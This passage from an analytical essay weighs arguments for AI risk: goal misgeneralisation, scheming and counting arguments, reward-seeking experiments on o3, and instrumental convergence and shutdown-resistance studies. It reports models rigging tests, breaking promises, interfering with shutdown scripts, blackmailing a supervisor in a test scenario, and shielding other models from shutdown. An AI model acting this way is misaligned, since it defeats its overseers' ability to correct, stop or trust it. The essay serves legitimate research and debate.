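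But the repair depended on knowing what to vary. The game generates its levels at random so that agents learn general skills, and the training levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always in the same place. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position in training, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese was appearing over quite a large region.

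Sometimes the correct generalisation is unclear. Another of their agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, as Cotra's remark about colour would suggest. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the spare keys and they earned no reward.

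### Cotra's heir

These agents knew nothing about their designers, so none of them was hiding anything. Cotra's analogy of the young heir is about systems that do know about their designers. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no trusted adult to ask and no CVs or references, and has to choose using whatever interview or work trial an eight-year-old can devise. Some applicants, whom Cotra calls saints, want to look after the child's interests. Sycophants want to please the child in the short term, and schemers want the company for their own purposes. All of them have reason to do well in the trial, so the child can learn very little from a good performance about which kind of applicant gave it.

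Cotra describes how a schemer might arise without anyone rewarding deceit. In her example, a model is trained to design drugs. Early in training, understanding physics and chemistry better nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model acquires a drive to understand them. Later it learns enough about the world to recognise that it is in training and that its trainers want drugs. If it openly put science first, they would retrain it. It therefore designs excellent drugs for as long as they control it, and during that time its record looks the same as that of a model that wants what its trainers want.

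Cotra's analogy of a child hiring an adult to run a company understates how much control developers have. Job applicants' characters are already formed, whereas training shapes a model's character from random weights. Developers can also run the same model thousands of times in different situations and change it between trials, which an employer cannot do with an applicant. Cotra reports that optimists find the analogy too anthropomorphic. It also does not establish how many of the applicants are schemers, who feign loyalty to pursue their own goals.

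### Counting the goals that fit

Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* includes a *counting argument* for expecting training to produce schemers, models that do well in training as a way to get something they want later. To get a high reward without scheming, a model needs fairly specific goals, close to what training rewards. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training helps it achieve that goal. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the possible models that would get a high reward, and other things being equal, one should expect training to find a schemer. A broader version of the argument is that countless unintended goals fit the training data, but only a few intended ones do.

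Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who shares their view, quotes a draft of their essay in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). Suppose a network is learning to add single digits. There are 100 problems, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and 19 possible answers. If the network trains on 50 of the problems, there are 19⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁴, ways to answer the other 50, and only one of them is addition. By that reasoning, the network should get the rest wrong. Belrose and Pope's own example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. It got the test problems right, even though the proportion of all functions that fit its training problems and would get even half of the test problems right is too small to compute with standard high-precision tools.

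Gradient descent, the training algorithm, starts from random weights and makes small changes, rather than drawing a function at random from a list, and some functions are far easier to reach this way than others. Turner thinks a sounder argument would require an estimate of how much of the space of possible weights leads to scheming, which depends on how many ways a network can implement each function.

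Turner says Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said he had always meant counting settings of the network's weights, or using a formal measure that favors whatever a short program can produce. Turner replies that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to count in it, which he says Hubinger also accepts, and that the short-program measure has little to do with neural networks.

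The critics are right about the count, but the addition example proves less about goals than it seems to, because the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. The CoinRun agent would pass a similar test, since it could handle levels with the coin in its usual place. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent was still skilled but did not pursue the intended goal. Good performance on unseen data is no evidence of which of two goals a network has learned if those goals lead to different behaviour only in situations unlike the training data.

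Leaving aside the number of alternative goals, the dispute is about which goals are easy to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn substitutes for the intended goal that depend on simpler features or bring more frequent rewards. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences, tested them in more than 250 new environments, and found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. This fits Belrose and Pope's view that the number of alternatives matters little, but it is not very reassuring, because the feature designers care about may not be the salient one.

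According to Cotra, optimists think the easiest model for training to find may be one that answers every question honestly, rather than one that is honest only when people can check, while pessimists think it is a schemer. Turner wrote that he was removing a bad argument for danger, not arguing that alignment is easy.

### What reward does to a network

Turner also objects to the idea that a system trained with rewards will want reward. He thinks the word "reward" has misled people. In the algorithms developers use, reward controls how strongly each attempt changes the weights. Nothing in the mathematics makes the system represent reward or care about it.

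*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula that makes this concrete. In a common method of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average, scaled by the spread. A behaviour then gains weight with each batch of attempts according to

Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where Δθ is the gain in the behaviour's weight on a logarithmic scale, π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage, and κη is a constant of the training recipe.

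For example, suppose that half of a model's attempts fix a bug properly, with an average advantage of 0.2, while 1% rig the tests, with an average advantage of 2. Leaving out the constant, proper fixing gains 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 per batch and rigging gains 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Rigging has ten times the advantage per attempt but spreads more slowly because the model seldom tries it. If rigging reached 10% of attempts and kept its advantage, it would gain 0.20. The Beam team found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps to predict its behaviour afterwards, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically during it. They could predict the changes better by combining frequency with advantage.

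On this account, a system can become very good at earning reward without any thought of it. Turner therefore objects to treating the circling boat as a preview of a future AI that decides to pursue its own reward signal. Training had directly reinforced the boat for circling, whereas the future AI would have to come up with the idea of pursuing reward. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, is far more worried than Turner but draws much the same distinction in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). He reserves *reward-seeking* for a model that reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that. By this definition, the boat was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, while a model that would like to rig its tests but refrains because a grader might notice is reward-seeking even though it hasn't hacked anything.

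Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a model's goal, but leaves open the possibility that it could. If a model begins some attempts by working out what the grader will check, and those attempts score above average, the update strengthens that way of thinking as it would any other. Turner himself says the best argument on the other side is that human brains learn partly from reward signals, and people often come to care about something closely tied to those signals.

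In 2024 Turner wrote that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. He also limited his conclusion to models that get pretraining and a light round of RLHF. A commenter asked about very long training on tasks that reward only the outcome, until the system learns to pursue outcomes in general. Turner agreed that this might be dangerous, because a system trained to be an agent may well become one, but he did not think disaster was the obvious result. Developers have since moved much closer to this kind of training, so his conclusion applies to less of what they now build.

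### Habits or goals

If training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded attempts, a model might end up with thousands of separately strengthened habits and no overall goal. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models in roughly this way. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences its actions and can be triggered by particular contexts. In an example that goes back to Turner, a pattern makes an AI system grab any trash that appears near the centre of its view. Such a system might tidy a whole street without having tidiness as a goal.

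Even the CoinRun agent gives this view some support. It had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect. Langosco and colleagues found that each had learned a different substitute for the coin. The actor had learned to move in a particular direction, while the critic had learned to value a particular location. If one small network can have two wrong goals, it is hard to be confident that a large one has a single goal.

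It matters whether a model's errors come from a single wrong goal or from unrelated habits. A single wrong goal would lead to errors that serve the same end in many situations, and such errors could add up to a plan. Unrelated habits should produce scattered errors, more like ordinary bugs. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes present misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent", but finds that the errors increasingly seem to come from one family of motives, centred on doing well in training and evaluations.

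One way to test whether a model is pursuing a goal or following a habit is to change what the goal would require and see whether the behaviour changes too. This is a better test than consistency, since habits can also be consistent. A model that writes code in a certain style to satisfy the grader should switch when it learns that the grader prefers another style, but a model that does so out of habit should not.

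### An experiment on reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in July, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI and supervised by Meinke, wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, about what different parties prefer. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the automatic grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never described how an AI model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy writes in the style it has learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the users.

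The researchers applied this to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3, a version with no safety training. They set the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, against fictional European Union laws about code style. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, o3's tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, which makes it less likely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

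They then replaced coding style with a more important behaviour. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then turns out to need it to finish the work. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
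|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate in the table. Learning that leadership wanted honesty hardly changed that rate, but learning that the grader favoured honesty brought it almost to zero. The pattern was similar in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator. In another example, a user asked for an odd number while accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model reasoned that it should disregard the user. The researchers picked this example because it was striking.

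These results come close to supplying the case that Turner said did not exist. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training. So in at least some models, a representation of the grader helps produce the rewarded behaviour and is more than a description people have applied to the results.

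One experiment supports only limited conclusions. It followed one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and tested versions of o3 that customers did not use. The growth was clear in two of the four main tasks but uncertain in the other two, as someone who believes that models learn context-dependent habits would expect. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property that a model has in particular kinds of situation rather than a trait of the model as a whole.

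They also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tasks. In a course project, vigji (2026), *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training may not have instilled reward-seeking, or the test may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents extensively to get reliable results, and had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

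### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking may teach a model more than one particular way to cheat. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the test files. The one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The fake documents were about coding style and never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit tests.

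In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar spread from cheating to other behaviour. Højmark and colleagues summarise this work as showing that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can make it misaligned more broadly, on prompts unlike those in its training. One explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. The finding matters for the third step of the argument because a fault in the objective led the model to learn wider misbehaviour that the reward had not measured.

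The same work also offers the other side a simple remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. Taking the shortcut then no longer goes against what people want, so the model is less likely to learn that it should act against their wishes. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial fix that can still lead to bad generalisation. Even partial success counts against the idea that the model has fixed bad motives, because what a model learns from a reward seems to depend on what the developers told it about the task.

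### Why reward-seeking might spread

The experiments show that reward-seeking grew in one training run, but not why. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They aim to test quantitatively what people have so far mostly argued about in words. Varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a mathematical toy model, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

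The formula from the Beam report shows how this could happen. Suppose a model trains in a single environment, where a trick that works only there appears in 10% of attempts and reasoning about the grader appears in 1%. If both have an advantage of 1, the trick gains 0.10 per batch and the reasoning gains 0.01. Now suppose there are 100 environments, each with its own trick, and each batch comes from one of them. Each trick is reinforced only when its own environment comes up, so it gains 0.001 per batch on average, while the reasoning is reinforced in every environment and still gains 0.01. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start.

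But doing what the user wants is a general strategy too, and variety should favour it for the same reason. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader is faulty. On those tasks, a model that reasons about the grader can earn more than one that tries to help the user, so training favours the wrong strategy. A mainstream researcher could fairly conclude that developers should focus on improving graders, which is ordinary engineering work that they have strong commercial reasons to do.

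Better graders would remove that pressure but might not remove the trait. The CoinRun repair worked because a few training levels had the coin somewhere else, and an agent that ran to the right lost reward on them. As Højmark and colleagues point out, nobody can build a corresponding level for reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full reward whatever that is, so more training, or more varied training, would not penalise reward-seeking.

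In Cotra's terms, the experiments have found sycophants, although the counting argument was about schemers. A sycophant is easier to manage, because it behaves well for as long as it expects someone competent to be checking. But Højmark's test can't rule out schemers, because a model that pleased the grader only to protect some other goal from retraining would give the same results as one that cared about approval for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says that motives of this kind are far from certain to arise and that AI systems are unlikely to end up with clear-cut versions of them.

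Meinke is more confident. He thinks current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, and he gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the harm. He argues that surely nobody had rewarded the agents during training for hacking another company, so they must have arrived at it by pursuing a high score in a situation where hacking would help. A simple bundle of rewarded habits does not easily explain the break-in. Lambert's reading, that the agents were attempting the task people had given them, explains it more easily, because an agent pursuing the task and an agent pursuing the score might both have broken in. The two would behave differently if they learned that the grader would mark down any result obtained by hacking, even one that completed the task. The agent pursuing the score would stop, at least while it expected the grader to find out.

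## Whether a wrong goal would lead to seeking power

The fourth step of the argument builds on the fact that switching off an agent stops its progress, whether it is pursuing a high score or the finished task. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine would have reason to protect itself whatever its objective, even if it were otherwise indifferent to its own survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

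Bostrom's thesis combines a claim that certain aims are useful to agents with a prediction that agents will pursue them. Few people dispute the first claim, and the researchers Gates interviewed mostly objected to something else. The prediction is harder to defend, because a useful aim can have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits, and the agent may also care about things that count against pursuing it.

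### The coffee robot and the brakes

In September 2019, LeCun shared on Facebook "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador for *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, evolution gave humans a survival instinct, which led to the urge to dominate others, but AI never had to evolve, so it has no such instinct. Several well-known researchers replied in the comments, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

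Stuart Russell answered with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. It has no emotions or survival instinct, but it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Suppose that delivery is worth 1 and that there is a 0.1 chance that somebody switches the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.9. If it disables the switch first, it is certain to deliver, but the effort reduces its reward by *c*. Its expected reward is then 1 − *c*, which is more than 0.9 whenever *c* is below 0.1. In Russell's own example, the robot has a button that disables the person instead, and pressing it doesn't reduce the reward, so any chance of a shutdown is enough to make pressing it the better choice.

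LeCun replied that he understood this perfectly well, but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared it to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, when nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. He expected designers to put safeguard terms in the objective and keep a way of adding more. Even a superintelligent machine, he argued, would be vulnerable to physical attack, and a second machine with similar computing power, built only to neutralise it, would win.

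The safeguard works in the example. With a penalty of 0.5 for disabling the switch, disabling it is worth 0.5 − *c*, which is less than 0.9 whatever the value of *c*. But the penalty applies only to disabling the switch, and the robot could also lock the kitchen door or send the person on an errand. If locking the door reduces the value by 0.02 and prevents a shutdown equally well, it is worth 0.98, and the robot has the same reason to lock the door as it had to disable the switch before the penalty.

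Designers can also penalise locking doors, and then penalise the next trick the robot finds. Or they can penalise anything that makes the robot harder to switch off, but then they have to specify what counts, which is the same problem as in the second step. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many caveats to list and strong commercial pressure to start selling before the list was good enough. LeCun expected designers to add terms to the objective as problems appeared. He gave the example of his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks, and later time spent in the app, when these turned out to have bad effects.

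Russell took the same example as proof of his point, because a system connected to billions of people had been running on the wrong objective. LeCun found it unremarkable because people had noticed the problem and fixed it. Both descriptions are accurate, but Facebook could change the objective partly because its software did nothing to prevent the change, and Russell was worried about machines that would prevent it.

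LeCun also pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself and anyone can turn it off. This is correct, but it depends on the job being short. Suppose the objective is 100 deliveries, with a 0.1 chance before each one that somebody switches the robot off for good. The robot will make about nine deliveries on average if the switch works and all 100 if it disables the switch. Disabling it therefore increases the expected number of deliveries unless doing so loses the robot more than about 91 of them.

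Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate, and they might build protector robots whose only purpose is to stop other robots from killing. In effect, he argued that *c* is large. If interfering with the switch brought a 30% chance that people would catch the robot and scrap it before it delivered, interfering would be worth at most 0.7, and the robot would do better to leave the switch alone. This is a good reason to expect weak systems to accept shutdown. It is a weaker reason to expect strong systems to do so, because *c* is much smaller for a system that can interfere without anybody noticing. Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have gentler options than killing, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

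Bengio, who was then much less worried than he is now, tried to mediate. He thought the central disagreement was over whether people could handle misaligned objectives. He wasn't sure they could, though it seemed reasonable to think they would learn to. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem and Russell was not. He later added his own worry that more powerful agents can more easily exploit gaps in their objectives and do more damage when they do, which leaves less time to react.

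By the end, LeCun listed considerable common ground: nobody can predict every effect of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. He thought the remaining issue was the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity. That is mostly a disagreement about the fifth step. LeCun also thought the discussion was premature because nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. This was fair in 2019, but companies now sell agents that do some of this.

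### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell wanted to change the kind of objective rather than add more penalties. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the person about the plan and let her decide whether to switch the robot off. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the plan is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10, and that she knows which.

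| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (chance 0.6) | If the plan is bad (chance 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 6 because the person lets a good plan go ahead and stops a bad one. The robot has a reason to keep its off switch working because she knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this more generally. If the person is rational and knows what the plan is worth to her, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

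This depends on how reliable her decision is. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong about the plan. In this example, any robot that thinks its plan is probably good will defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that was 99% sure its plan was good would override anyone who made mistakes more than 1% of the time.

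People would sometimes want a robot not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But they also find that the robot's incentive to defer shrinks towards zero as it becomes more certain about what people want. A system that had learned a great deal about people might therefore have little reason to defer to them, and its certainty could be mistaken.

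A more basic limitation is that the off-switch game assumes the robot is trying to serve the person from the start. A system that had picked up some other goal in training would learn nothing relevant to that goal from the person's opinion of its plan. The game is therefore a proposal for designing a machine whose aim developers can choose, and it does not affect the third step of the argument.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the requirement may be fairly easy to meet. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) compares an artificial agent to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but wouldn't attack him. The dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cared about people's wishes would take an emphatic request to shut down seriously, because the request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous.

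This is a reasonable objection to the idea that every imperfectly aligned system will resist being shut down. But it applies only if the agent cares about people's wishes for their own sake, and the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested responded mainly to what the grader rewarded.

Another approach is to make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins efficiently in whatever time they had, without preferring longer games to shorter ones. The agents learned this almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that such an agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one, even when the long one would bring far more coins. He argues that if the dangers are exaggerated, developers may be giving up performance needlessly.

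### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alex Turner, who was trying to prove a theorem about instrumental convergence when the Facebook debate broke out, later called the debate "really, really confused". He thought the participants should have specified an environment and a set of beliefs about the agent's possible objectives, then debated how likely it was that seeking power would be the best policy. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) answered a version of that question.

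They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and each state carries a reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. An *optimal policy* is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

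POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can't affect, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

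The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent that cares about the distant future can either shut down for good or settle in one of three other states. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other states makes settling in that state the best choice. There are three ways to make the swap, so for every reward function that favours shutdown there are three that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that many environments in which an agent can shut down have symmetries like this, and that in these environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

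The proof doesn't assume a survival instinct, so it answers LeCun and Zador's original argument. It doesn't answer their argument about safeguards, because "most" refers to all mathematically possible reward functions, and designers don't pick one of those at random. The result also depends on the environment. For example, a car on a one-way street with four places to stop keeps the most options open by staying at the first. But if each place has a random reward, there is a 75% chance that the best one is further on, so the optimal policy usually gives up options.

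The result is even harder to apply to trained systems. No trained network is optimal, and finding the optimal policy for anything like the real world would take unlimited computing power. A critic told Turner that an optimal policy is more like a cheat sheet than a skill, and that studying optimal policies could mislead people about intelligent agents. Turner disagreed at the time but has since written that the critic was right and that ignoring him was a serious error. Turner has also argued that a trained network may not pursue the reward function at all.

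Later papers tried to close these gaps. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They showed that a decision procedure tends towards power if it is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to any of many others. This covers some procedures that are far from optimal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered an agent that has learned a reward function consistent with its training and then meets a new situation in which it can shut down. Training didn't determine the rewards there, so one can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, the swap makes it avoid shutdown.

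According to Thorstad, their conclusion requires the agent to be equally likely to learn every reward function that fits its training. He objects that someone who has never seen an albino snake still knows not to steal an unattended one, because they have learned about theft in general. Similarly, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. He has a point, and Belrose and Pope made the same one against the counting argument for scheming. Turner himself drew the connection in 2024, joking that writing his two power-seeking papers had made him an expert on irrelevant counting arguments.

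Turner went further in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), which lists "power-seeking" among the terms that bring in conclusions nobody has argued for, and claims that much of the case for expecting AI accidents rests on "subtle word games". He thinks such words led him to waste about 3,000 hours of work. Alignment researchers who replied largely agreed that the terms are suggestive, but some denied that the better arguments depend on them. Turner still thinks the theorems may have some bearing on a system that plans internally towards a goal of its own, and he worries about people building agents and telling them to carry out large projects.

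Rob Bensinger of MIRI has defended a version of the argument that seems to avoid the question of which goals an agent has. He claims that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some hugely ambitious technological aim would very probably kill everyone if carried out, so the danger lies in the task. Turner replies that no AI system picks plans at random. A system with a real aversion to lying or killing could reject the dangerous plans and keep looking, though it might succeed less often. Its training determines whether it accepts that lower success rate, though the size of the drop depends on the world.

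*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), another formal analysis, reaches a more moderate conclusion. It finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but doubts that the claim predicts much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. It considers the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Thorstad similarly argues that an agent may have several goals, some of which an existential catastrophe would ruin, so the usefulness of survival doesn't imply that the agent would resist shutdown when resistance would be catastrophic.

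### Telling models to shut down

Since 2025 researchers have been able to test whether real models resist shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The Palisade Research team gave each model a list of maths problems, which it fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a message warning that running the command again would shut it down. A model that interfered with the shutdown script could answer the remaining problems.

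Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user told them to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% once the user gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Oddly, models were less likely to obey when the instruction appeared in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing rules. Resistance despite an explicit instruction reached as high as 97%.

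A team at Google DeepMind suspected that it was unclear to the models which instruction mattered more. Its paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials for each version. The team counted any response other than immediately running the command as a failure to comply.

| What the model learned from its instructions or messages | Complied at once |
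|---|---|
| The next command will shut it down | 7% |
| Also, in advance, that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Also that shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| Also that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| A shutdown request that comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The clarified instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 trials each. (With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be up to about 0.3%.) The team concluded that the test gave little evidence of a survival drive. The models seemed to be trying to finish their maths. In a third of the cases where Gemini didn't comply, its reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

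These results fit the coffee robot example well. The models resisted shutdown when it would stop them finishing the task, as Russell would expect, and accepted it once the task was over, as LeCun said the robot would. An explicit safeguard also worked, at least in this setting.

Palisade's researchers agree about the cause of the resistance, which they never attributed to a wish to survive. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), which reviews tests by Palisade, Anthropic and Apollo, also explains it by the pursuit of goals combined with tools and awareness of the situation. The two sides dispute how reassuring this explanation is. A commenter on Google DeepMind's write-up argued that resisting shutdown in order to finish a task is instrumental convergence. This raises the dispute over unlisted actions again. Current models also care about following instructions, the commenter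 wrote, so a clear instruction can suppress any one unwanted behaviour, but nobody can write an instruction against all of them.

Neel Nanda, one of the investigators, replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model works out that a shutdown would stop it from completing its current task. In the general kind, training has given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following explained everything in the test. The commenter didn't think a separate general kind was necessary, since a model that reasons well about one task after another will keep finding that survival helps. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can fix the narrow kind with better task instructions, whereas a general tendency might persist despite them.

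One recent result doesn't fit either explanation easily. Fortune (2026) reported in April on a University of California study in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of *other* models. Saving another model doesn't obviously help with a task. The researchers suggested that models may be reproducing patterns in human writing about protecting others, or may have a general aversion to causing apparent harm. If so, this complicates LeCun and Zador's argument about evolution, because language models, though they never evolved, learned from text written by people who did.

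### The comparison with talking apes

In the best-known test of self-preservation, in 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute thought the field was concluding too much from stories like this. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare the field with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

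A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and by 1978 many researchers expected a breakthrough. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee, Nim, had signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. In one "sentence" of sixteen signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and language that attributes intentions to models without justification. They think that in many tests, researchers give a model two conflicting goals and then report that it sometimes follows the wrong one. A model might waver in the same way if researchers told it to recommend one dessert and then informed it that another was better, and nobody would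 consider that an existential threat.

Google DeepMind's results support their point about conflicting instructions. But wavering over a shutdown is a fault, unlike wavering over dessert, because people need a system to stop when they tell it to, even if another instruction conflicts with that.

Their criticism of the blackmail test is harder to answer. The scenario ruled out other ways of achieving the model's goal and put it under strong pressure, so it shows that the model can produce blackmail but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. They compare a model in such a test to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but is harmless in real life. The comparison is a good reason not to infer that the model has a gangster's desires. It is less reassuring about behaviour, because an agent playing a role, unlike an actor with a prop gun, may have access to real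 email accounts.

Palisade's researchers agree that examples of bad behaviour don't explain why a model behaves that way, and that readers should ask how hard somebody searched for the prompt that produced it. They say resistance appeared in about the second thing they tried. Their shutdown study also answers some of the complaints. Summerfield and colleagues had found no peer-reviewed papers among the main evidence for scheming in July 2025, but the study has since appeared in a journal, and it reports rates of resistance for thirteen models and many variations of the instructions. Thorstad points out that the most persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and that the results for most of the other models could count as evidence against a widespread problem.

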